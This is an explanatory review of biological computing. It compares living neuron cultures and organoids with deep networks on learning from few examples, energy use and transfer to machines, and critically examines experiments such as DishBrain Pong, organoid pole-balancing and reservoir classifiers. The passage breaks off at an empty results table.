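# Living neurons compared with deep networks: sample efficiency, energy use and transfer to robots and vehicles

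## What is claimed for living neurons, and how it can be measured

Biological computing with neurons means growing nerve cells outside a body and using them to process information for a machine. The cells usually grow in a flat layer, called a culture, on a chip fitted with electrodes. Some laboratories instead grow organoids, which are small balls of brain tissue made from stem cells. Experiments began in about 2000, and outsiders can now rent living cultures over the internet from companies such as Cortical Labs in Melbourne. People who build these systems often claim that living neurons learn from fewer examples and use less power than deep networks, the layered artificial neural networks behind most current AI. Some add that engineers could copy whatever gives neurons this advantage. Testing these claims requires knowing how each kind of network changes with experience and deciding what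 to measure.

### How neurons and deep networks change

A neuron holds a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. If it climbs past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage jumps and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. This event is called a spike. It travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it releases chemicals that raise or lower the next cells' voltages. Spikes from one cell all look much alike, so the information lies in which cells fire, how often and when. Neurons are silent most of the time, and *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes much of their energy efficiency to this silence.

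Activity also changes the synapses, a property called plasticity. In the usual textbook form, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weaker when it fires just after. The rule depends only on when those two cells fire, not on any goal or error. Plasticity makes neurons awkward to use as a component, because the pulses that carry information into the tissue also gradually rewire it.

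A deep network is closer to a very long formula. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if a given weight rose slightly, and moves that weight a small step the other way:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

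Here L is the loss and η is the step size. Suppose a network has a single weight, w = 1, and predicts w × x. For x = 2 it predicts 2, but the correct answer is 6, so the squared error is 16 and its slope with respect to w is −16. With η = 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6. Large networks have billions of weights, and a step that improves the prediction for one example can worsen it for another, so training needs small steps and many examples.

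Deep reinforcement learning covers the common case where nobody can supply the right answer, only a reward after the fact. One standard algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. After an action earns reward r and leads to situation s′, gradient descent moves the estimate towards r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the highest estimate for any next action, multiplied by a factor γ slightly below 1. The early estimates are nearly worthless, and the agent has to try random actions to improve them, which accounts for much of the trial and error such agents need.

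An experimenter cannot do this to a culture, because she has no access to the individual synapses and no way to calculate a gradient through them. She can only send pulses and see what changes. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, marks this difference by using "training" only for the algorithmic optimisation of artificial networks and "learning" only for improvements that come from the cells' own plasticity.

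### Joining cells to a computer

An electrode array connects the cells to software. It is a chip whose contacts deliver small pulses and pick up spikes from nearby cells. Cortical Labs sells one inside a unit called the CL1, which can also warm and feed the cells. According to *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), the CL1 array covers eight square millimetres and has 64 electrodes, 60 of them open to users, for roughly 800,000 human neurons. Other counts vary a lot. Schottlender and colleagues give the CL1 about eight million neurons, while Zhou and colleagues seeded at most 200,000 on each chip. By any of these counts, there are thousands of cells per electrode. Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) write in *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* that sparse arrays give only general information about nearby cells,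 while dense ones can resolve single cells but produce more data than a computer can easily process in real time.

Software on one side of the array, the encoder, turns the state of a task into pulses. Suppose the task is a bat-and-ball video game, and x is the ball's position along the court, from 0 at the far wall to 1 at the paddle. A rate encoder converts x into a pulse frequency:

F(x) = F_min + (F_max − F_min) × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

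With limits of 4 and 40 pulses per second, a ball at the far wall produces 4 pulses per second, one halfway to the paddle produces 22, and one at the paddle produces 40. Zhou and colleagues use this formula for a different task, searching for food on a small simulated grid. The range of 4 to 40 comes from *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), in which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected cultures to the game Pong and signalled the ball's other coordinate by choosing which electrode to stimulate.

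A decoder turns spikes into an action. The simplest kind counts them. For example, activity in one patch of the array might move the paddle up, and activity in another might move it down. If the "up" patch produces 30 spikes against a resting level of 20, and the "down" patch produces 45 against a resting level of 40, the paddle goes up because 30/20 is the larger ratio. Zhou and colleagues correct for resting activity in this general way because cells never cover a chip evenly, and a crowded patch would otherwise dominate.

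The culture then receives feedback, a further burst of stimulation that depends on the result of its move. In the Pong experiment, a hit was followed by a brief, regular burst and a miss by random pulses. This design was based on the theory that neural tissue tends to change its activity to make its input more predictable. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 review that feedback could be based on other principles, probably with different results. The loop is closed when the cells' activity changes the task and the task changes the input the cells receive.

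Zhou and colleagues write the whole chain as y = d(b(e(x))), where e is the encoder, b the biological network and d the decoder. This notation is useful for specifying which of the three is changing. In their trials, e and d stay fixed while the culture plays, so any improvement during a trial has to come from b. In reservoir computing, the experimenter instead feeds signals through the culture, gives it no feedback, and fits a simple statistical decoder to the responses. This can classify inputs quite well, but as Kagan and colleagues point out, the neurons do not learn to associate an input with a desired response. All the learning happens in the decoder, so a good score shows little about how quickly neurons learn.

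### Two meanings of sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much performance a learner gains per example, or per interaction with its task. Let S(n) be the score after n interactions. One can fix a target score and ask for the smallest n at which S(n) reaches it. Or one can fix n, the interaction budget, and compare the scores. These sound like the same measurement, but they can put the same learners in opposite orders, as in this invented case:

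| Episodes played | Learner A's score | Learner B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 5 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 | 45 | 30 |
| 50 | 48 | 60 |
| 200 | 50 | 90 |

With a budget of 10 episodes, A outscores B by 40 to 10. If the target is a score of 60, B reaches it in 50 episodes and A has not reached it after 200. The choice of budget or target matters as much as the choice of measure. If the target is lowered to 30, A needs 5 episodes and B needs 20, and if the budget is raised to 50 episodes, B scores higher than A.

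In the top row, A scores 25 before any experience, perhaps because the layout of the electrodes happens to favour useful moves. After 20 episodes A still has the higher score, but it has gained 20 points while B has gained 30. Whether A is the more sample-efficient learner depends on whether the measure is the score reached or the points gained, so a comparison should also report the starting score.

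Zhou and colleagues used both measures. They compared cultures with DQN agents after equal numbers of moves, and they counted the episodes the DQN agents needed to match the score the cultures reached after five episodes. Most studies in the field report less. Schottlender and colleagues found that performance metrics vary between experiments and that platforms share no common benchmark. Practical limits also favour short comparisons, since a culture plays in real time and lives for months at best, whereas a simulated agent can run overnight at many times normal speed. When reading a claim about sample efficiency, it helps to check how much play the experimenters allowed before comparing scores.

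### Power, energy per decision, energy per learned task

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts (joules per second). For living cultures, tissue power is what the cells themselves use, while system power is what everything that keeps them alive and connected uses, including pumps, heating, amplifiers and the computer that runs the loop. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts for the hardware that supports and interfaces with the cells.

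A slow device can draw little power and still use a lot of energy, because the energy per decision is the power multiplied by the time one decision takes. Zhou and colleagues' best settings include two speeds. At the faster one, a move takes two seconds and the feedback after it takes another four, so at 22.7 watts each move uses about 136 joules.

Energy per learned task is the power multiplied by the time needed to reach a stated level of skill, so the figure depends heavily on which stages are counted. A session of 150 such moves lasts 15 minutes and uses about 20,000 joules, roughly what an electric kettle uses in ten seconds. But Zhou and colleagues spent about 4,000 hours of play searching for stimulation settings that worked. At the power of a single unit, that comes to about 91 kilowatt-hours, roughly 16,000 times the energy of the session. The cells had also spent 60 days maturing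 at body temperature before the tests began. Engineers tune the settings of deep networks too, so a fair comparison counts the search for both systems or for neither.

One might hope to avoid this bookkeeping with the usual rating for processors, arithmetic operations per second per watt. Zhou and colleagues reject that for cultures, I think rightly

Living neurons do not perform discrete arithmetic, and nobody yet knows how to state what they compute, so the common unit for comparing them with deep networks has to be the finished task.

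### The claim and its three parts

Cortical Labs says on its website that its neural systems need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks". The 2025 review by Kagan and colleagues, ten of whose eleven authors work for the company, opens more cautiously by calling brains "the most data- and energy-efficient information-processing systems currently known". It later warns that in a young field the promise may overshadow the progress. In *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, the paper that gave organoid computing its name, Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) expect organoid computing to bring "greater energy and data efficiency".

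Smirnova and colleagues also quantify the expectation. They write that people learn to tell "same" from "different" in about ten examples and honeybees in about a hundred, while ten million were not enough for the machines in a 2018 test. They multiply the saving in data by the saving in power and conclude that a machine needs ten billion times more energy than a person to learn a new task. Multiplying is valid because energy per learned task is power × time per example × number of examples, but it assumes, as they say, that an example takes a machine as long as it takes a person. Computers usually get through examples far faster. They offer these comparisons only to illustrate the brain's efficiency, and caution that an organoid computer's power demands would be very different from a human body's because cell culture uses so much energy.

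Nearly all of this evidence comes from whole brains, but the systems on offer are cell cultures. Feng Guo, who builds organoid computers at Indiana University, also reasons from brains to cultures in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. He argues that the brain runs on 20 watts and that silicon would need at least a million times more power for similar computing power. A layer of cells on a chip has almost none of the brain's sense organs, body, specialised regions or evolved wiring, so whether it keeps the brain's efficiency has to be tested by experiment.

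The claim is easier to test in three parts.

The claim about data is that cultures learn from little experience. To test it, researchers must first show that the cells learn at all, using controls such as chips without cells and games without feedback. They can then compare cultures with artificial learners on the same task. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues' *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), for example, compares them with deep reinforcement learning. Studies of how fast animals and people learn are evidence about brains, and only indirectly about cultures.

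The energy claim is that cultures learn using little energy. Testing it requires power readings for the whole system and a task that both the culture and the computer have learned to the same standard. The energy claim can be false even if the data claim is true. A culture might learn a game in fewer moves than a deep network and still use more energy, if each move takes seconds and the life support runs continuously.

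The transfer claim is that machines could gain these advantages too, either by having living tissue control a robot or by copying the tissue's principles. The copying approach has had supporters from early on. Smirnova and colleagues hope for new "neuromimetic AI algorithms", and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist whose theory lay behind the Pong feedback, told Fortune (2020) that he had always assumed his ideas would go into neuromorphic chips, silicon chips modelled on neurons. The evidence comes from robots steered by living cells, software with learning rules borrowed from biology, and power measurements on neuromorphic hardware doing real work. The transfer claim is independent of the claims about sample efficiency and energy use. Cultures could prove efficient because of cell chemistry that no chip can reproduce, and a rule taken from the study of whole brains could improve a drone even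 if no culture ever learned anything useful.

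## Experiments on whether cultured neurons learn

When a dish of neurons gets better at a task, the cells, the software around them, or both may have changed. News reports tend to describe all three cases as neurons learning. Telling them apart requires knowing which parts could change during the experiment.

### Pulses that stop at the right response

Much later work builds on an experiment that Shahaf and Marom published in 2001. They grew neurons from rat cortex on an electrode array and chose one spot as the input and a group of neurons elsewhere as the output. They wanted the output group to fire more within 50 milliseconds of a pulse at the input. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* describes the protocol as a repeated cycle in which the experimenter pulses the input and stops as soon as the wanted response appears. At first the response seldom came inside the window, but after several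 cycles it came quickly and reliably.

A dish has no dopamine system to signal reward, so it is not obvious why stopping the pulses should teach the cells anything. The review *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity* treats the end of the pulses as the reward, since without them the network forms no further associations. Roughly, the pulses keep rearranging the connections until the experimenter stops them at a suitable arrangement. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity would fit this picture. The wanted response strengthens the synapses that produced it, and if the pulses then stop, they cannot undo that change.

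The software only monitored one group of neurons and switched off a stimulator. It followed the same rule in every cycle, so if the response became more reliable, the tissue must have changed.

It is less clear whether tissue reliably changes this way. Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten noted in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* (2010) that the result had proved difficult to repeat, then tried it themselves. Their cultures improved significantly on average, but the protocol did not seem to work in some experiments. Training also altered functional connectivity, a measure of how closely one neuron's firing follows another's, far more than a similar period of random stimulation or none. The comparison with random stimulation matters because any stimulation disturbs a culture, and the disturbance was larger when the pulses depended on what the cells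 did. Still, the cultures acquired only one response to one fixed pulse.

### Pong, step by step

Pong is harder because the right response depends on where the ball is. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues called their 2022 Pong system DishBrain. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, gives the system's settings. The team put about a million cortical cells on each chip, some from mouse embryos and some grown from human stem cells. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position with 75-millivolt pulses.

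The software moved the paddle by comparing spike counts in two pairs of "motor" regions elsewhere on the chip. The loop took about five milliseconds to turn a spike into an updated pulse.

If the paddle met the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second, and play continued. If it missed, the cells received 150-millivolt pulses at random moments on randomly chosen electrodes for four seconds. After another four seconds without pulses, a new rally began. A session lasted 20 minutes and averaged about 69 rallies per culture. Each miss stopped play for eight seconds, so feedback and pauses took up roughly nine of the 20 minutes, leaving a little over nine seconds of play per rally.

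A paddle that moves at random still hits the ball sometimes, so evidence of learning has to come from comparisons with controls. The 2022 paper reported apparent learning within five minutes of play, in the form of longer rallies, and no such gain in control conditions such as chips without neurons. The cultures still played poorly, missing the ball about once every 17 seconds at 69 rallies a session.

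The encoder, decoder and feedback rule stayed fixed, so any improvement during a session had to come from whatever was on the chip. But the culture may not have learned to associate the ball with the paddle. Stimulation could make a culture more active as the session goes on, which would move the paddle more and cover more of the court. Control sessions without feedback help rule out this explanation.

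Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues point out in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* that other researchers connected a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer with no cells, to a version of Pong and reported that it too could learn. A rising score alone therefore shows that past stimulation affects present responses, but evidence from the cells is needed to show that synapses are responsible.

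In a follow-up study, the DishBrain team analysed recordings from 285 sessions of play and 147 sessions of rest. They reduced each recording to a small set of representative channels and measured how strongly activity in each pair of channels was correlated. These correlations changed during play. The team interpreted the change as highly sample-efficient plasticity and then compared the cultures' scores with those of deep reinforcement learning. But playing cultures receive electrical pulses almost constantly while resting cultures receive none, and patterned stimulation through eight electrodes will alter the correlations whether or not the cells learn. A fairer control would be a culture that receives the pulses recorded from another culture's game but cannot influence them.

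### Why random pulses might teach

The designers chose this feedback because of Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living systems act to keep their inputs predictable. Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, explained it to Scientific American using an empty drink can. The world is manageable if a person who reaches for the can gets it, but if the can sometimes turns into a chicken or a firework, no action has a dependable result.

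The principle has a mathematical form. "Surprise" in this theory means self-information, as Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. The surprise of an input o, measured in bits, is

surprise(o) = −log₂ p(o)

where p(o) is the probability that the system's internal model gives to that input. After a miss in Pong, each pulse arrives at one of eight electrodes at random. Even a perfect model can give each electrode a probability of only 1/8, so each pulse carries at least 3 bits of surprise from its location alone, and its random timing adds more. The burst after a hit is always the same. A model that has come to expect it with a probability of 0.95 has a surprise of about 0.07 bits.

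A system cannot usually calculate its surprise directly, because that would mean considering every possible cause of an input. Friston's proposal is that it reduces a quantity called free energy instead:

F = surprise + D

D measures how far the system's current estimate of the causes is from the best estimate its model allows, and it is never negative. Free energy is therefore never lower than surprise, and reducing it tends to reduce surprise too. A system can reduce free energy by improving its model or by acting to make its inputs more predictable. No model can predict random pulses, so the system has to act to prevent them, which in Pong means hitting the ball.

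This is an elegant reason to expect learning, but it does not identify which synapses change or how. The experiment also leaves room for a simpler explanation, because the two kinds of feedback differ in more than predictability. A hit triggers ten pulses at 75 millivolts on every electrode within a tenth of a second. A miss triggers about 20 pulses at twice the voltage, spread over four seconds and followed by a long pause. If strong stimulation keeps disrupting a network's connections until the stimulation stops, as in the account of Shahaf and Marom's cultures above, the same drift towards hitting could occur without any internal model. An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the voltage, duration and pause after a miss unchanged but delivering the pulses in a fixed, repeating order. If the learning depends on predictability, cultures should learn much less from this feedback.

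### The argument over "learning" and "sentience"

Many people objected to the phrase "learn and exhibit sentience" in the 2022 paper's title. Thirty researchers signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), published in *Neuron*, where the experiment had also appeared. They wrote that the 2022 paper had drawn a lot of positive coverage but also a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". They accused the team of overselling the work, using terms without support and leaving out earlier research, and they worried that the resulting confusion would feed ethical debates.

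In a reply in the same issue, Kagan and colleagues say they meant the word to be deflationary. In the free energy literature, sentient behaviour is another name for active inference, meaning action that keeps inputs in line with a model's predictions. They add that researchers have proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence and that their usage fits many of them. They concede that they did not cite some of the work their critics named, and blame limits on space. They agree that ethical debate should not rest on misunderstandings, and propose that future papers include glossaries.

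Critics of the word "sentience" have the stronger argument. Under its technical definition, the word adds nothing to the finding that cultures adjusted their activity in a game, and most readers will take it to mean feeling. The concern about ethics was also reasonable. *Playing Brains*, a later paper on the ethics of DishBrain, has "silicon sentience" in its subtitle.

Other objections concern what the cells were doing. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' site, called Pong a metaphor laid over stimulus and response. It argued that predictable stimulation reinforced random firing that happened to go in the right direction, and that a computer could have drawn the same signals as a hundred other scenes. This description is fair, but it does not count against learning, because an agent trained by DQN on Pong also receives and returns numbers. A specialist whose comments the Science Media Centre published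 on the day the paper came out took a middle position, finding the result unsurprising because networks in the brain adapt to input in this way, and calling what the dish did "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

### Organoids that balance a pole

The best-controlled evidence of learning from feedback comes from a different laboratory, at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Robbins and colleagues connected organoids grown from mouse stem cells to a simulation of the cart-pole problem, a standard exercise in control engineering. The controller pushes a cart left or right, with up to 10 newtons of force, to keep a pole hinged on it from falling. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 16 degrees. A controller is less likely to do well by chance here than in Pong, because small errors soon bring the pole down. The team released a preprint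 in December 2024 and published the study in Cell Reports in 2026.

The researchers first mapped each organoid by recording its spontaneous activity to locate individual neurons, then stimulating each neuron 50 times and measuring how often the others responded within 18 milliseconds. A person then used this map to pick two neurons to receive the pole's angle, encoded as a pulse rate, and two whose firing would push the cart. Five to twelve other neurons would receive training pulses. If the organoid never balanced the pole for more than ten seconds in its first 15-minute cycle, the researchers chose new input and output neurons.

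The organoid received training pulses only after an episode ended, and only if its last five episodes were shorter on average than its last 20. For example, if the last 20 averaged 12 seconds and the last five averaged 9, it received a burst of pulses lasting about 300 milliseconds.

The experiment had three conditions. In the "null" condition, the neurons received no training pulses. In the "random" condition, the software picked five training neurons at random. In the "adaptive" condition, a reinforcement learning algorithm picked a pair. It kept a value for every possible pair, raised that value when balancing improved after the pair was pulsed, lowered it when balancing got worse, and used these values to choose later pairs. Robbins compares the algorithm to an artificial coach.

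For a cycle to count as proficient, the organoid's best episodes had to be good by the standards of luck. The team took the time that marked off the longest tenth of episodes in the cycle and checked whether it exceeded 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1 percent of performance by a simulated controller acting at random. The preprint gives these results:

| Training pulses | 15-minute cycles | Proficient cycles |
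|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Five neurons chosen at random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Pairs chosen by the algorithm, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Pairs chosen by the algorithm in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

The university's announcement, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026), compares 46 percent under adaptive training with 4.5 percent under random training. This comparison overstates the benefit of adaptive training, because the higher figure comes from separate experiments that used adaptive training throughout, while the lower one comes from experiments that switched conditions from cycle to cycle. Within the switching experiments, the figures were 22.8 percent under adaptive training and 4.4 percent under random training, which is still a large difference.

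The random condition's 4.4 percent is only three cycles out of 68. That condition also used sets of five neurons, while the adaptive condition used pairs, so the two differ in the kind of pulse as well as in how the software chose it. The statistical tests count each cycle separately, but the preprint's data come from only 16 organoids, and good cycles tended to cluster over several hours. Cycles from the same organoid are not independent, so the reported p-values probably overstate the certainty of the result. Still, these problems don't seem enough to explain a fivefold difference.

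Both the software and the tissue changed. The algorithm learned which pulses helped. But it sent no pulses while the pole was up, and the pulses it did send went to neurons other than the four that handled the task, so the organoid had to do the balancing. Early in one successful cycle, the organoid's responses to the pole's angle had no clear structure. By the end, they followed a smooth curve centred near the upright position. A simple search through pulses would not produce that curve unless the tissue's responses had shifted.

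After each 15-minute training cycle the organoid rested for 45 minutes, and UC Santa Cruz reports that its performance then fell back to baseline. David Haussler, a senior researcher on the project, suspects that lasting improvement will need more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use for learning. Robbins describes the result as moving an organoid from one state to another, which may be the right description. According to the preprint, the same pulses could help at one time and harm at another, depending on the network's state. The algorithm had a real effect in steering the tissue towards a useful state for a quarter of an hour, but the training would have to be repeated to restore the skill an hour later.

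### How long a change can last

In *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks* (2025), Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues tested human organoids about 14 weeks old for properties that memory depends on, without giving them a task. They aimed theta-burst stimulation, a rhythmic pattern that neuroscientists commonly use to strengthen synapses in brain slices, at a single neuron in each well of the chip. Each neuron received four rounds of bursts, 13 minutes apart.

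Seven of ten wells became more active straight after the bursts, while the other three, which had been quieter to begin with, did not. In the seven, the network became more tightly connected after every round. Between 60 and 180 minutes after stimulation, connectivity was not significantly different from before, and the network's overall firing rate was back to normal.

Some individual neurons did change. In all seven wells, some fired steadily more or steadily less than before for the full 180 minutes. In a comparison recording without stimulation, only one neuron in 40 drifted like this. Single cells can therefore change lastingly even when the network as a whole looks unchanged. This helps make sense of the pole-balancing result, because a skill needs many changes that fit together, and a few altered neurons don't provide them. However, the organoids in the two experiments came from different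 species and were trained differently.

In the same study, Alam El Din and colleagues found that AP5, a drug that blocks a receptor needed for many kinds of plasticity, alone stopped the network's bursts of firing. This makes it harder to use such drugs to prove that learning depends on changes in synapses. If an organoid on the drug failed to improve at a task, it might be because its synapses could not change or because it could no longer carry the signals the task depends on.

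### When the decoder does the learning

Reservoir computing avoids the difficulty of teaching tissue, because the experimenter trains only the decoder. Researchers hope that thousands of interacting neurons will respond differently enough to similar inputs for a very simple decoder to tell the inputs apart.

However, a good score may not depend on the cells. If the stimulation pulses already distinguish the inputs clearly, a decoder could use them directly, without the tissue. The cells cannot add information about the input; they can only lose some of what the pulses carry or make it easier to extract. The most useful number in these studies is therefore the score of the same decoder when it receives the stimulation pattern instead of the neural response.

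In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) tested whether Braille letters could be identified from organoids' responses to electrical pulses. They slid a touch sensor on a robot arm across the 26 letters of the Braille alphabet, ten times at each of five depths, making 1,300 recordings. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, each with its own electrode, and used the strength and timing of the touch in each region to set the number, width, delay and amplitude of the pulses. The organoids were half a millimetre across and were kept at FinalSpark, a company whose platform the researchers operated remotely. The researchers then used a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, to predict the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode.

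Guessing would give about 4 percent accuracy. Accuracy was between 57 and 67 percent with single organoids and 83 percent with three together. The same classifier scored 82 percent when it read the pulses directly, without an organoid.

So a single organoid made the letters harder to identify, and adding two more recovered roughly what the encoder had put in. Liu and colleagues argue that the tissue earns its place when the data are noisy. They disturbed half of the channels in several ways and repeated the test:

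| Disturbance | Pulses alone | Three organoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 83% |
| Gaussian noise | 55% | 83% |
| Uniform noise | 67% | 82% |
| Missing values | 59% | 72% |
| Extreme values | 65% | 68% |

These differences come from tests that added noise at different points. In the pulses-alone test, the researchers corrupted the description of the stimulus, while in the organoid test they corrupted the spike counts after the cells had responded. No organoid received a noisy letter, so the table doesn't show that living tissue cleans up bad input. Sending corrupted pulses into the organoids would test that. The table does show that this classifier tolerates noise better in spike counts from three organoids than in a list of pulse settings. The organoids also received no feedback, so the experiment offers no evidence about learning in the tissue.

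An earlier study gave better evidence that the living cells contribute to the result. In 2023, Sumi and colleagues grew rat neurons in connected clusters and used their responses to classify spoken digits. They trained a decoder on one set of recordings but did not train the neurons. The decoder could also classify a separate set, which it could not do when it read the inputs directly. The neurons seem to have reduced differences between recordings that were irrelevant to the category.

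In *From Neural Activity to Computation* (2025), a group in Italy delivered images of digits to a culture through some electrodes, recorded the response through the rest, and trained a linear classifier on it. They also ran the task on a standard artificial reservoir to check whether living neurons have any advantage over simulated ones. Their follow-up, *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing* (2026), moved from shapes like those on a digital clock to MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. In that study, accuracy declined moderately from day to day as the culture matured. The plasticity that Shahaf and Marom relied on is a drawback in a reservoir, which works best when it stays the same because the decoder is trained on one particular set of responses.

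Engineers at Princeton grew neurons through a soft three-dimensional mesh with dozens of electrodes inside it, instead of on top of a flat array. Wevolver's *New 3D device harnesses living brain cells for computing* (2026) puts the number of neurons at about 70,000. The device could distinguish pulses that differed in location or timing. The team followed the network for more than six months and then, according to bdnews24's *Princeton scientists integrate living neurons into a computer for energy-efficient AI* (2026), trained an algorithm to recognise the patterns. Because the algorithm did the learning, the experiment is an advance in reading and stimulating neurons but doesn't show that they learn.

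Brainoware, the 2023 organoid system from Feng Guo's group, is harder to classify because the tissue may have changed as well as the decoder. Its encoder turned features of speech into pulses of different strengths at different electrodes, and a trained decoder interpreted the responses. The system handled recordings of Japanese vowels and predicted a chaotic series of numbers. Performance improved as the organoids gained experience, and Alam El Din and colleagues describe the work as showing plasticity in the network, a form of unsupervised learning. The organoid received no feedback on whether its answers were right, so this kind of learning differs from that in Pong or pole balancing.

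### A living network that generates signals

All of these reservoirs classify an input. In March 2026 a team from Tohoku University and Future University Hakodate published a study in which rat neurons helped to generate a signal of their own. The output was a weighted sum of the neurons' activity:

z(t) = w₁r₁(t) + w₂r₂(t) + … + wₙrₙ(t)

Here each r is the recent activity at one point in the network, and each w is an adjustable weight. A method called FORCE learning compares the output z with a target, such as a sine wave, and continually corrects the weights to keep the error small, while the output goes back into the culture as stimulation. Once the weights are right, experimenters can remove the target and let the loop run by itself, with the output driving the neurons and their activity producing the next stretch of output.

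The system produced sine, triangular and square waves, and one culture could learn sine waves with periods from 4 to 30 seconds. The system also reproduced the Lorenz attractor, a mathematical path that never quite repeats. The researchers used tiny channels to guide the neurons into separate modules. Without the channels, cultures tend to fire all at once, which gives a decoder few distinct signals to combine.

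Neuroscience News' *Wetware AI* describes this as training living brain cells, but according to the abstract it reprints, the team trained "a simple linear decoder with fixed feedback weights". The cells' irregular firing did settle into orderly trajectories when the feedback came on, but that can happen without any change to a synapse, just as a swing moves differently when someone pushes it in rhythm. The researchers list the stability of the signal after training as something to improve, which suggests that the loop tends to drift once the corrections stop.

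### Doom

In 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, the 1993 shooting game. The character wandered along corridors, fired at enemies and died often. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, developed the system at a hackathon that the company organised with Stanford University, by combining the neurons with a standard learning algorithm. Scientific American reports that the combined system did better than the algorithm alone, and takes this as a sign that the cells contributed to the learning.

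If the hybrid outscores the algorithm alone at Doom, that is a sign that the neurons contributed to the score. The article does not specify whether the algorithm adjusted the encoder, the decoder or both, and the interpretation depends on this. If it trained the decoder, the culture could have served as a reservoir, whose fixed, complex responses made the game easier to read. If it trained the encoder, it might have found pulses that reliably trigger useful spikes. The neurons could also have supplied some of the randomness that reinforcement learning needs to discover good moves. In each of these cases, the hybrid could beat the algorithm without any learning in the synapses.

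The cells did receive feedback on the same plan as in Pong, so they may well have learned something. A few changes to the set-up would help to find out:

| Change | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Replace the spikes with zeros | Whether the trained software can play by itself |
| Replay spikes from an earlier game | Whether the spikes must relate to the current game, or only add variety |
| Replace the culture with a simulated network of fixed connections | Whether any complicated reservoir would do as well |
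| Scramble the feedback while the software trains as usual | Whether the cells gain anything from being told how they did |
| Freeze the software and let the cells keep playing with feedback | Whether the cells improve through their own plasticity |

For a fair comparison, the software would need to train from scratch for each replacement. A decoder fitted to one culture will do badly with almost any other source of spikes, so without retraining, a sudden drop in the score would only show that the decoder no longer matched its input.

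The most direct test is to freeze the software in the Doom experiment so that only the cells can change, as in Pong. If scores kept rising, and rose less with scrambled feedback, the cells would be learning the game. A flat score would be harder to interpret, because the software might already have found the best use for that culture, or the cells might have learned early and then stopped.

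## Cultured neurons against deep reinforcement learning

Two studies, both involving Cortical Labs researchers, have given living cultures and deep reinforcement learning the same task and compared their scores. In both, the encoder and decoder stayed fixed while the cells played. This removes the main doubt about the Doom system, which is that its trained decoder may begin to choose the moves without the cells. Sean Cole himself warned in notes on his code that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*).

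The remaining questions about these two studies are whether the algorithms had a fair chance and how much of the cultures' lead comes from how the researchers chose which results to compare.

### Seventy rallies of Pong

*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2025 article discussed above, compares 174 DishBrain Pong sessions by human cells and 110 by mouse cells with three standard algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains one part of a network to choose actions and another to estimate how good the situation is, then favours actions that turn out better than estimated. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) works similarly but limits how far one update can change the agent's behaviour.

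The cultures played an average of 69 rallies in 20 minutes, so the team gave each algorithm 70. It trained 150 networks per algorithm, each from a different random start, and rescaled every run to 20 minutes. For a software agent, "the first five minutes" therefore means the first quarter of its run.

The team measured hits per rally, the share of rallies lost on the first ball (aces), and the share with at least three hits in a row (long rallies). Between the first five minutes and the last 15, the human and mouse cell cultures both improved on all three measures. For hits per rally, the p-value was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ for human cells and 6 × 10⁻⁶ for mouse cells. None of the algorithms improved significantly on that measure with any of the three kinds of input. The only algorithm to improve significantly on another measure was A2C, which had more long rallies with two of the three kinds of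 input.

Those are trends, and a learner can improve a lot and still play badly. The preprint plots average scores instead of listing them, but it does report which groups differed significantly over the last 15 minutes:

| What the algorithms received | Hits per rally | Aces (fewer is better) | Long rallies |
|---|---|---|---|
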